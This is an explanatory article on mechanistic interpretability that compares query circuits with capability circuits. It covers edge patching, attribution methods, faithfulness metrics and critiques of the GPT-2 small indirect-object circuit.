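# Query circuits and capability circuits: explaining one answer of a language model versus explaining a general skill

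## What a circuit is and how one is found

A circuit is a small part of a neural network's computation that accounts for something the network does. People who look for circuits in a language model usually want to know either how the model does a kind of task or why it gave a particular answer. A capability circuit accounts for one skill, such as picking out the indirect object of a sentence, across many prompts, while a query circuit accounts for the model's output on a single prompt.

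Wu and Barez (2026) introduced the term "query circuit" in *Query Circuits*, where "query" means a prompt. Both query circuits and capability circuits belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a trained network's internals to work out what it computes. Researchers find both kinds with largely the same tools.

### The model as a graph

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and an MLP block, a small network that works on each position separately. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*,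 layer $l$ updates the vector $h$ at position $i$ by addition:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $f$ is the output of its MLP block. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Every head and every MLP block reads from the stream and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the total into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of being the next token.

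Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can split what a component reads into the token's starting vector and the output of each earlier component. They can therefore draw the model as a computation graph whose nodes are the attention heads, the MLP blocks, the input and the output, with an edge wherever one node's output feeds a later node. A circuit is a subset of these edges.

Even a small model has many edges to choose from. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, has 158 nodes on this scheme, but Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Nearly all of these edges end at attention heads, because a head reads the stream through three separate projections and each earlier node has an edge to all three. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, also small by present standards, has 386,713 edges. Some researchers use smaller nodes, such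 as single neurons or sparse features (learned directions in the activations that are easier to interpret), which makes the graph larger.

### Patching and ablation

Hanna and colleagues use prompts such as "Tirana, the capital of", which the model should continue with "Albania". To find the edges that carry the city's identity, researchers need a second prompt that lacks it, such as "Brasilia, the capital of". They call the original the clean prompt and the variant the corrupted prompt. In patching, they run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its activations, the vectors its components output. They then run the model on the clean prompt, swap in a saved activation at one place, and observe how the output changes. Swapping a node's activation changes what every later node receives from it, but researchers can also limit the swap to one edge so that it changes what only one later node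 receives.

Patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, and patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates those that deal with the language. Both prompts in the Tirana example call for the name of a country, so patching will not reveal the components that only establish that a country should come next, however much the model depends on them.

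Ablation is the general term for removing an activation by replacing it with another value. Three common replacements are zero (zero ablation), the activation's average over a set of prompts (mean ablation), and a patched value. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, and setting many activations to zero can put the model into states it never reaches in ordinary use. Mean and patched values keep the model closer to normal, and they remove only the part of the activation that varies across the prompts.

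The choice of ablation can decide which edges belong to a circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines a toy transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program, so the right answer was available. The program computes what share of the characters so far are "x". The only useful information one edge carries is the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the edge, whereas patched ablation replaces the information with an identical copy, so the circuit can leave the edge out. Earlier work had graded three search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although the methods used or imitated patched ablation, and none had fully recovered it. Once Miller and colleagues matched the ablation types and had all three methods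 score edges directly, each one recovered the circuit perfectly.

Researchers usually measure the effect on the output with the logit difference, the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a wrong one. On 190 capital-city prompts, GPT-2 small's logit difference between the right country and the corrupted prompt's country averages 6.12; on the corrupted prompts, it averages −6.72. A component that raises the logits of all countries equally doesn't change the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer this measure because contributions to the residual stream add up almost linearly in logits, whereas an increase of 2 logits can add 1 percentage point of probability or 40, depending on the starting probability. However, a patch that simply damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and so increase the difference, which is why they advise checking the two logits separately.

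### The indirect effect of an edge

The indirect effect of an edge is the change in the output score when one patches that edge and lets the rest of the model run as usual. Wu and Barez write the score of an edge $e$ as the average indirect effect over a set of prompts $D$:

$$a_e = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q \in D}\Big( L\big(M(q \mid \mathrm{do}(e \leftarrow e'))\big) - L\big(M(q)\big)\Big)$$

$M(q)$ is the model's output on prompt $q$, $L$ is the output score, and $\mathrm{do}(e \leftarrow e')$ means that the corrupted activation $e'$ replaces the clean one on that edge.

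Suppose the logit difference on the Tirana prompt is 6.0, and patching the edge from head A to MLP block B lowers it to 4.5. The indirect effect is 4.5 − 6.0 = −1.5, so the edge was carrying something that favoured "Albania". If patching another edge raises the logit difference to 6.7, the effect is +0.7, so that edge worked against the right answer. On prompts about two other capital cities, patching the edge from A to B changes the logit difference by −0.7 and +0.1. In a search for a capability circuit, the edge's score is the average over the three prompts, (−1.5 − 0.7 + 0.1) / 3 = −0.7. In a search for the query circuit of the Tirana prompt, $D$ contains only that prompt, so the edge's score is −1.5.

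Wu and Barez point out that the effects of patching individual edges are not additive. If one edge has an effect of −1.5 and another −0.8, patching both in the same run might give −3.9 or −1.6 instead of −2.3. A list of single-edge scores is therefore a rough guide to the combined effect of a set of edges.

### Scoring all the edges at once

Measuring indirect effects directly takes a separate run of the model for every edge. That is 32,491 runs per prompt for GPT-2 small, and over 32 million for a dataset of 1,000 prompts. Larger models have more edges, and each run takes more compute.

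Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids this by using gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output score changes when an activation changes slightly. One backward pass through the network, the same operation used in training, computes the gradients at every node at once. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the corrupted and clean activations estimates the effect of a full swap. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the calculation as a single line of code.

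The estimate goes wrong where the score is locally flat. Suppose an activation is a single number, 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output score rises by 2 for each unit of activation up to 2, then stays level. Replacing the clean activation with the corrupted one lowers the score from 4 to 0, a true effect of −4. But the gradient is zero at the clean value, so EAP estimates the edge's effect as zero.

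EAP-IG, for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, is the remedy that Hanna and colleagues proposed. It averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the estimate is

$$a_{(u,v)} \approx (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v\, L\Big(M\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)\Big)$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and the corrupted prompt, $z$ and $z'$ are the starting vectors of the two prompts, $m$ is the number of blends, and $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. In the toy case with $m = 5$, the activation takes the values 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4.0. The gradients there are 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.8, and 0.8 × (0 − 4) = −3.2. That is much nearer to −4, and more blends would close the gap. With $m = 1$ the only "blend" is the clean prompt itself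 and the formula reduces to EAP. (Signs vary between papers. Hanna and colleagues use a loss, the output score times −1, and Wu and Barez subtract the activations in the other order.)

Hanna and colleagues chose five blends after finding that three worked about as well. The method then takes five forward and backward passes, plus one run on the corrupted prompt, no matter how many edges the model has.

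The estimates are not very accurate for individual edges. Across six tasks on GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scores correlated with true patching scores at above 0.8, better than EAP's did, but both methods had large errors, and EAP-IG's were not consistently smaller. EAP-IG was better at ranking the few dozen most important edges, and on most tasks this was enough for its circuits to reproduce the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's. Among the exceptions was the indirect-object task with the logit difference as the score, where circuits from true patching scores quickly recovered more than 80% of the model's performance, while those from EAP-IG levelled off at around 60%.

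EAP-IG still became the default. The version described here had the best average performance on *MIB*, a benchmark that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built to compare such methods, and Wu and Barez use it for that reason. EAP-IG no longer leads everywhere. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradients with a different scoring rule, RelP, and reports that on Llama 3.1 its circuits came closest to the full model's behaviour on three of the benchmark's five tasks and second closest on the other two.

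*Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that EAP and EAP-IG need a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one. A script can produce thousands of corrupted prompts for a templated task, but for a question a user typed, someone has to decide which cue to remove.

### From scores to a circuit

Once every edge has a score, researchers usually fix an edge budget, which is the number of edges the circuit may contain. The obvious procedure is then to take the highest-scoring edges until the budget runs out, but this can leave disconnected fragments. Suppose the budget is three edges and the candidates are input to A (0.9), B to output (0.5), input to C (0.4), A to B (0.2) and C to output (0.1). The top three don't form a complete path from input to output, so the resulting circuit transmits nothing. When Hanna and colleagues pruned the dead ends from EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges for a subject–verb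 agreement task, nothing remained.

Their own procedure works backwards from the output. At each step, it adds the highest-scoring edge among those that lead into a node already in the circuit. In the example, it adds the edge from B to the output, then the edge from A to B, and then the edge from the input to A, which completes the path.

They rank edges by absolute size, ignoring the sign. Keeping only edges that help the right answer would give a circuit that performs better, but it would leave out the parts of the model that work against that answer, which also shape how the model behaves. The same edge can also help on one prompt and hurt on another. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry that rescored edges on resamples of the data and dropped those whose sign kept changing. The entry also balanced helpful edges against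 harmful ones and replaced greedy selection with an exact optimisation. Its circuits mostly matched the full model as closely as EAP-IG's or slightly more closely, but they were much further off on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 (a distance of 0.45, against 0.14 for EAP-IG).

No rule determines how large a circuit should be. A larger circuit generally reproduces more of the behaviour but explains less. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the model's edges and at least 85% of its performance. Mueller and colleagues avoided choosing a single size by testing each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it.

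### Sufficiency and necessity

A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour alone. To test this, one runs the clean prompt and corrupts every edge outside the circuit, so that each node $v$ receives

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \big( i_e\, z_u + (1 - i_e)\, z'_u \big)$$

with $i_e = 1$ for edges in the circuit and 0 for the rest. (In this formula $z_u$ is whatever $u$ puts out during the test run, when $u$ may itself be receiving partly corrupted input.) If the full model's logit difference is 6.0 and the circuit alone gives 5.2, the circuit comes close to being sufficient. Researchers call this closeness faithfulness and have several formulas for it, among them the Normalized Faithfulness Score and Normalized Deviation Faithfulness. One can also run the corrupted prompt and restore the clean activations inside the circuit, but Miller and colleagues warn that the clean signal can then travel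 along edges that the circuit leaves out.

A circuit is necessary if the behaviour fails without it. To test this, researchers corrupt the circuit's edges and leave everything else clean. If the logit difference drops from 6.0 to −5.0, the behaviour depends on those edges. If it only drops to 4.0, the rest of the model can produce the answer by another route, so the circuit is not necessary, even if it passed the sufficiency test.

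Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why corrupting and restoring a component can give different results. Suppose a node C responds only when A and B both send their signal. Corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one in an otherwise corrupted run does not bring it back. If C needs only one of the two signals, restoring either one brings the answer back, and corrupting only one changes nothing. The indirect effect corrupts one edge at a time, so two edges that can substitute for each other may both score near zero even when the model needs at least one of them. Real models contain such backups. When researchers ablate certain heads, other heads take over part of their work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that the backup makes up about 70% of the loss, so ablating the original head still has a measurable effect, but one that is less than a third of the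 head's real contribution.

Even when a circuit passes the sufficiency test, other sets of components may do equally well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) therefore objects to presenting one set as "the" mechanism based on patching results. The paper treats necessity as a claim that the output for a specific input would have been different without these components. Anyone who explains a single answer by pointing to a circuit probably means something similar, but a good sufficiency score does not establish it.

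### What a circuit is relative to

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and accept that what counts as a circuit depends on the method. The method involves at least five choices: the graph, the prompts, the corrupted prompts (or whatever else supplies the replacement values), the output score and the edge budget. Changing any of these can give a different set of edges for the same model. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone does not define a best circuit.

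A capability circuit and a query circuit may have the same graph, output score and budget, but they differ first in the prompts used to find them. For a capability circuit, researchers assemble a dataset of prompts that all call for the same skill, then score and test edges on the average over those prompts. For a query circuit, they score and test edges on a single prompt.

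## Capability circuits and the indirect object example

In the search for a capability circuit, a dataset $D$ of prompts stands in for the skill. Researchers average the edge scores over $D$ and then judge the finished circuit $C$ by its average performance on $D$. Wu and Barez give the usual formula for this, the Normalized Faithfulness Score:

$$\mathrm{NFS}(C) = \frac{L(C(D)) - L(M(D'))}{L(M(D)) - L(M(D'))}$$

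$L(M(D))$ is the full model's average output score on the dataset, $L(C(D))$ is the average with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $D'$ contains the corrupted versions of the prompts. A circuit scores 1 if its average equals the full model's average on the clean prompts, and 0 if it equals the full model's average on the corrupted ones. If the model averages 3.5 on the clean prompts and 0.1 on the corrupted ones, a circuit that averages 3.0 scores (3.0 − 0.1) / (3.5 − 0.1) = 0.85.

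Averaging the edge scores makes it less likely that an edge enters the circuit because of one outlier. But an edge that changes the logit difference by −2 on half the prompts and by +2 on the other half averages zero, so it is left out even though it affects every answer. Scores can also cancel within a single prompt, because most automatic methods add up an edge's scores over all token positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured this for GPT-2 small on prompts that call for an indirect object. Letting scores at different positions cancel changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while rankings computed the same way on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%.

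### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied capability circuit in a language model. In its example prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". "Mary" is the indirect object, and "John", which appears twice, is the subject. The dataset combines 15 sentence templates with 100 first names and a short list of places and objects, and uses both orders of the two names. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

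Wang and colleagues propose that the model follows three steps:

1. Identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

To find the heads that carry this out, they worked backwards from the output. They replaced what each head sends directly to the output with its value on a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names, and looked for the heads whose replacement changed the logit difference most. They then searched in the same way for the heads that feed into those heads, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes.

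| Class | Heads | What they do on the example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | At "went", copy information about the "John" before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and give the same signal by this other route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and turn the name mover heads away from "John" |
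| Name mover heads | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Largely take over when the name mover heads are ablated |

A head "attends" to a token when it takes information from that token's position. The S-inhibition heads (S for subject) affect the part of the name mover heads' input that determines which tokens those heads attend to. The standard term for this part is "query", which is unrelated to the "query" in "query circuit".

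Wang and colleagues tested these roles separately from the circuit as a whole. To check that the name mover heads copy names, they computed what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest logits in over 95% of cases, against less than 20% for an average head. They also asked what the S-inhibition heads pass on. It could be the repeated name itself or the position of its first occurrence, so they patched in these heads' outputs from altered prompts in which one or both of these had changed. With unrelated names in the same positions, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the same repeated name but the first two names swapped, it fell to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". The six combinations they tried fit a simple sum fairly well:

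$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position information is the original and −1 if it points to the other name. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, −1 for the other name and 0 for an unrelated name. The heads mostly pass on the position of the repeated name, a detail the three steps leave out.

The circuit makes up 1.1% of the model's attention heads, counting each head at each token position separately. This figure excludes the MLP blocks because Wang and colleagues left them running in all their main experiments. The task also depends on these blocks. Ablating any one of them after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of those later blocks at once lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

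### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues scored the circuit on three criteria, using mean ablation for each. They computed the means separately for each template, over prompts with three different names. Below, $F$ is the average logit difference over the dataset, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit $C$ without the heads in $K$.

**Faithfulness** is measured by $|F(M) - F(C)|$, the difference between the full model's score and the circuit's. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's average of 3.56.

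**Completeness** asks whether the circuit contains everything the model uses. If the model has two interchangeable routes to the answer, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete. One can expose the gap by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the model: the circuit then fails while the model carries on. Wang and colleagues therefore require

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

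to be small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit. There are too many sets to try them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small values, but a search that added heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. One of the sets it found combined two name mover heads, two induction heads and a previous token head, and Wang and colleagues could not say what such mixtures meant.

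**Minimality** means that the circuit needs every head it contains. A head passes the test if there is a set $K$ of other heads in the circuit such that removing the head along with $K$ gives a clearly different result from removing $K$ alone. With all four S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24, and putting one of them back raised it to 1.01. Every head passed a threshold of 1% of the model's logit difference, but some barely did. Restoring either of two backup heads raised the circuit's logit difference only from 0.41 to 0.45.

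They also tested a simpler circuit, without the backup heads, the negative heads and three others. It has half as many heads as the 26-head circuit, but its average was closer to the full model's, only 0.1 away. Its flaws appeared only in the completeness test, where removing random sets of heads from both the circuit and the model was enough to make their results differ. On the hardest sets, the two circuits did about equally badly. A circuit can therefore score well on faithfulness and still leave out a large part of what the model can use.

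### Three readings of the 87%

When someone says that this circuit explains how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, they may mean three things:

- On average over the dataset, the circuit performs about as well as the model.
- On each prompt in the dataset, the circuit's output is close to the model's.
- The model picks the name by the three steps that Wang and colleagues describe.

The 87% directly supports only the claim about the average. If a model gives a logit difference of 3.5 on every prompt, a circuit that gives 1 on half the prompts and 6 on the other half matches the model's average but is off by 2.5 on every prompt. Even a circuit that matched the model on every prompt could have heads that do something other than what the description says. Evidence for the description has to come from tests of what the heads do, such as the experiments on copying and position above, and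 from checking whether the description correctly predicts the model's behaviour on new prompts.

Some researchers have proposed stricter scores. Haklay and colleagues use "hard faithfulness", which checks whether the circuit's top token matches the model's on each prompt. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tests whether the circuit and the model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. A circuit that is slightly better than the model on 90% of prompts and much worse on the rest could match the model's average score but would fail this test. A circuit could still pass if its score were far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half, so passing doesn't establish that the circuit matches the model on each prompt.

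### How the score depends on the test

Miller and colleagues reran the faithfulness test on the indirect-object circuit, changing one choice at a time. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections (edges) between heads at particular token positions, but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores rose substantially. When the test used edges at the specified positions, which best fits what Wang and colleagues claimed, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model did. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) also reports a higher logit difference for this circuit than for the full model, after patching corrupted activations into the heads outside it.

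Miller and colleagues got lower scores when they ablated at every token position, or when they took replacement values from a single corrupted prompt instead of an average, though for edges this second difference was not statistically significant. Scores were higher when the average covered more prompts than the roughly seven per template that Wang and colleagues had used. They were also higher for prompts that named the subject first.

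Even the order of the arithmetic affects the percentage. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the percentage. Suppose the model's logit differences on three prompts are 4, 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3, 3.4 and 1.5. The circuit's total is 7.9 and the model's is 8.5, so the ratio of the averages is 93%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75%, 85% and 300%, which average 153%. Miller and colleagues also got much higher figures on the real data when they took the percentages first.

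Miller and colleagues then looked at how the scores varied across prompts and found a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Such scores are weak evidence about the circuit, because they can arise whenever the model's logit difference is close to zero. For example, if the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. But scores for the middle half of the prompts also spanned up to 50 percentage points, which a few outliers can't explain. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual prompts. They add that a good circuit should have low variance across its dataset, since otherwise researchers may have selected it partly because its errors balance out.

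Miller and colleagues advise researchers to match the test to the claim. If researchers describe a circuit as a set of edges, they should ablate edges, and if they specify token positions, they should ablate by position. The choice between zero and mean ablation depends on whether the circuit should also explain why the model outputs a name at all. Miller and colleagues found that no two of seven earlier circuit papers used the same method, so faithfulness scores from different papers are often not comparable.

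### The worst prompts

To see how badly a circuit can fail, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked at the prompts where its output is furthest from the model's. They measured the distance with the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \,\|\, C) = \sum_t M(t)\,\log\frac{M(t)}{C(t)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $t$ in the vocabulary and is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the model is certain of one token, a divergence of 0.42 means the circuit gives that token a probability of 66%, and a divergence of 2.49 means a probability of 8%.

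They ablated the edges outside the circuit with values from a corrupted prompt. In their main experiment, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, so the prompts in a pair could differ in place and object as well as in names. They also drew a million pairs with the same place and object, as in the dataset they started from.

| Pairs of clean and corrupted prompts | Mean | Median | 99th percentile | Maximum |
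|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any combination | 5.15 | 5.12 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Same place and object | 0.59 | 0.42 | 2.49 | 8.83 |

They defend the free combinations by arguing that none of the three steps depends on the place or the object, so changing either should do no harm. The combinations are a fair test of the description, but the exact figures are harder to trust. For two of the ten worst pairs, the paper lists the same name as the top output of both the model and the circuit, which is very hard to reconcile with a divergence above 13.

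The results for matching pairs don't have this problem, but they still count against the claim that the circuit covers each prompt. In one of the worst cases, the prompt describes Stephen and Jacob having fun at a house and ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model's top token is "Stephen", while the circuit's is "Jacob" by a wide margin. In all ten of the worst matching pairs the paper lists, the model predicts the indirect object while the circuit predicts the subject.

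These prompts are ordinary sentences from the original task. Many of the worst ones involve a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all the prompts by object and found that the circuit did especially poorly on these two. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts, but did not trace any such parts. The circuit also did poorly on some other objects, and the dataset has only eight objects.

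A GPT-2 small circuit did better on the same test. It handles sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17", which the model should continue with a later year. With matching pairs, the circuit's mean divergence was 0.08 and its maximum was 0.60. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely outputs were all acceptable years.

Sampling can bound how often large failures occur, though it can't establish the true worst case. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that, with 1,049 independent samples, the sample's 99.5th percentile has a 95% probability of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. One can easily generate that many samples for a templated task.

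### Prompts that repeat both names

According to the three steps, the model should have no name left to output when both names occur twice, because step 2 removes both. The original dataset contains no such prompts, so Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that mentions the indirect object again. The model's logit difference fell to 1.23, and the wrong name got the higher logit on 23.4% of prompts, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned the subject instead. The three steps correctly predicted where the model would be weak, but they can't explain why the correct name still got the higher logit on most prompts where both names were repeated.

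Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit as well as the model on such prompts. They added "Mary was happy" to the example so that it mentioned "Mary" twice, and in another version they added a further sentence about her so that it mentioned her three times. They generated 200 prompts of each type and divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's.

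| Mentions of the indirect object | Model | Published circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (original task) | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model did worse on the new prompts, as expected, but the circuit did almost as well as before or slightly better. The circuit did much better than the model on prompts that the circuit should not have been able to solve.

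Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the circuit was tested. In the published circuit, the duplicate token heads receive input from only one token, the second "John", because the search on the original prompts had found the paths from all other tokens unimportant. Mean ablation during the test therefore removes the signal that "Mary" is repeated but keeps the one for "John", so the circuit suppresses "John" and outputs "Mary". In the full model, one S-inhibition head attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John".

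They then looked for circuits that do account for the new prompts. They restored the paths from the second "Mary" to the duplicate token heads and the previous token heads, which added 10 edges to the original 110. The circuit's logit difference then fell to 1.62, or 77% of the model's. For prompts with three mentions, 20 additional edges brought it to 79%. They found no need for new heads. Starting from the published circuit made the search more likely to end up with the same heads, but they also measured the direct effects of all the other heads and found none that belonged among the name mover or S-inhibition heads.

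Nainani and colleagues take this as evidence that the circuit generalises well. Its heads do, since most of them keep their functions on the new prompts, but the published set of edges doesn't, since its score of 2.586 is far from faithful. The three steps don't generalise well either, because they don't cover the case where both names repeat. A previous token head that mostly attends to whichever name came first may partly explain what happens in that case, but Nainani and colleagues leave the details to later work.

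### Which failures count against the circuit

Defenders of the circuit can reply that Wang and colleagues only made claims about their own dataset and said that prompts with a repeated indirect object fall outside their analysis, so a failure on those prompts doesn't refute the 87%. This reply is convincing for the edges, since there is no reason to expect a circuit to contain paths that aren't needed for its dataset. It is less convincing for the three steps, which are described without reference to templates and seem to apply to any sentence with two names. It also doesn't address the uneven scores that Miller and colleagues found or the matching pairs of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, because both results use prompts from the original task.

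Another reply is that the tests cause some of the failures. This clearly applies to the circuit's inflated performance on repeated names and to percentages in the tens of thousands. It also partly applies to the KL divergence, which covers every token in the vocabulary, whereas Wang and colleagues only set out to explain the choice between two names. If the circuit gives too much probability to "them", its divergence goes up but the logit difference stays the same. But the 87% also comes from an ablation test, so anyone who dismisses a bad result because of the ablation should be able to explain why the ablation behind the good result was the right one. And in the worst matching pairs, the circuit picks the wrong name, so it fails on Wang and colleagues' own measure.

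These results all concern one small model, and most of the tests date from 2022 to 2024. Wang and colleagues took a first look at the next larger model, GPT-2 medium. It also has a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but not all of them attend to the two names, so the larger model may do the task in a more complicated way. The contrast with the circuit for years suggests that the gap between average results and results on individual prompts varies from task to task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) examines variation within the indirect object task further and describes separate circuits for the two name orders and for passive sentences.

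An average also doesn't show whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests the published circuit on 60,000 prompts. On 640 of them (1.1%), GPT-2 small prefers the subject to the indirect object. A rule that always outputs the indirect object would therefore agree with the model on 98.9% of the prompts without reproducing any of its errors. The paper keeps the original circuit and searches for additional head outputs that would make the circuit match those errors too.

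## The argument for explaining a single answer

A circuit that matches the model on average may still fail to explain the one answer that someone has to deal with. Wu and Barez give the example of a medical exam question. A 35-year-old man with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, has new leg pain that gets worse when his legs bear weight. The model has to pick the most likely cause from four options: avascular necrosis of the femoral head (death of bone tissue at the hip), a herniated disc, a narrowed hip joint or osteoporosis. The full model gives avascular necrosis, option A, a probability of 0.81, and the query circuit alone gives it 0.56.

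### Local and global explanation

Researchers distinguished local explanations, which cover one output, from global explanations, which cover a model's general behaviour, before they began studying circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes LIME, one of the best-known earlier methods, as strictly local. LIME makes small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. On the sarcoidosis question, it would delete different words, record the probability of option A each time, and give each word a weight. SHAP, a related method that considers combinations of input features, can give both local and global explanations.

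LIME's weights show which words mattered, but not what the model did with them. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) treats mechanistic interpretability as a third level of research, alongside local and global explanation. Wu and Barez instead apply the older local-global distinction within mechanistic interpretability, where a capability circuit is a global interpretation and a query circuit is a local one. *GFGE* (2026), a paper on classifying explanation methods, finds no agreement in the wider field on how "interpretation" and "explanation" differ. One view it describes is that interpretation is about how a model operates, and explanation is about why it produced a particular result.

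### The argument in outline

The case for single-prompt explanation combines points from several groups of researchers:

1. People who have to act on an output, or answer for it, ask about that output.
2. Researchers have found capability circuits for only a few tasks, mostly templated ones.
3. An ordinary prompt draws on several skills at once, so nobody can simply look up the right circuit.
4. Even where a circuit for the skill exists, the model may not have used it this time.
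5. Some explanations therefore have to start from the single prompt.

### Who asks about one output

Wu and Barez give two examples of when a single answer needs explaining. A medical AI agent decides whether a patient should have surgery, and the clinicians need to check that the decision doesn't rest on a spurious cue. An autonomous vehicle takes a wrong action, and someone has to find out what failed to assign responsibility. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), which proposes another way to trace a model's computation, frames the three main questions of mechanistic interpretability as questions about a single prediction.

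But an explanation of one answer is little help to an auditor, or to a hospital deciding whether to buy the medical agent, because both need to know how the agent will behave with thousands of future patients. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) concede this limit of their own single-prompt studies in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They describe the studies as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, and say that a failure to find problems would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

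This objection limits the use of local explanations but doesn't refute the claim that people need them. One case can also disprove a general claim. If a vendor claims that the agent never uses a patient's sex when it recommends surgery, one well-tested trace in which it did is enough to show otherwise. To support the claim, the vendor would need evidence from many prompts like those the agent will receive in use.

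The vehicle is the better of the two examples, because an accident investigator needs only an account of one past event. A clinician can often judge an answer without knowing how the model reached it. Doctors often treat sarcoidosis with steroids, and long-term steroid use can cause avascular necrosis, so option A makes medical sense whatever happened inside the model. The model's internal reasons matter more when the clinician can't check the answer and has to decide whether to trust the model. That decision, though about a single answer, also depends partly on how the model behaves in similar cases.

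### Few ready-made circuits

Wu and Barez observe that most circuit studies cover simple patterns, such as identifying an indirect object or continuing with a later year. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* uses four tasks that it describes as common in earlier work: identifying indirect objects, finding which object is in which box, adding numbers, and continuing a repeated sequence. All of these tasks are quite different from diagnosing leg pain.

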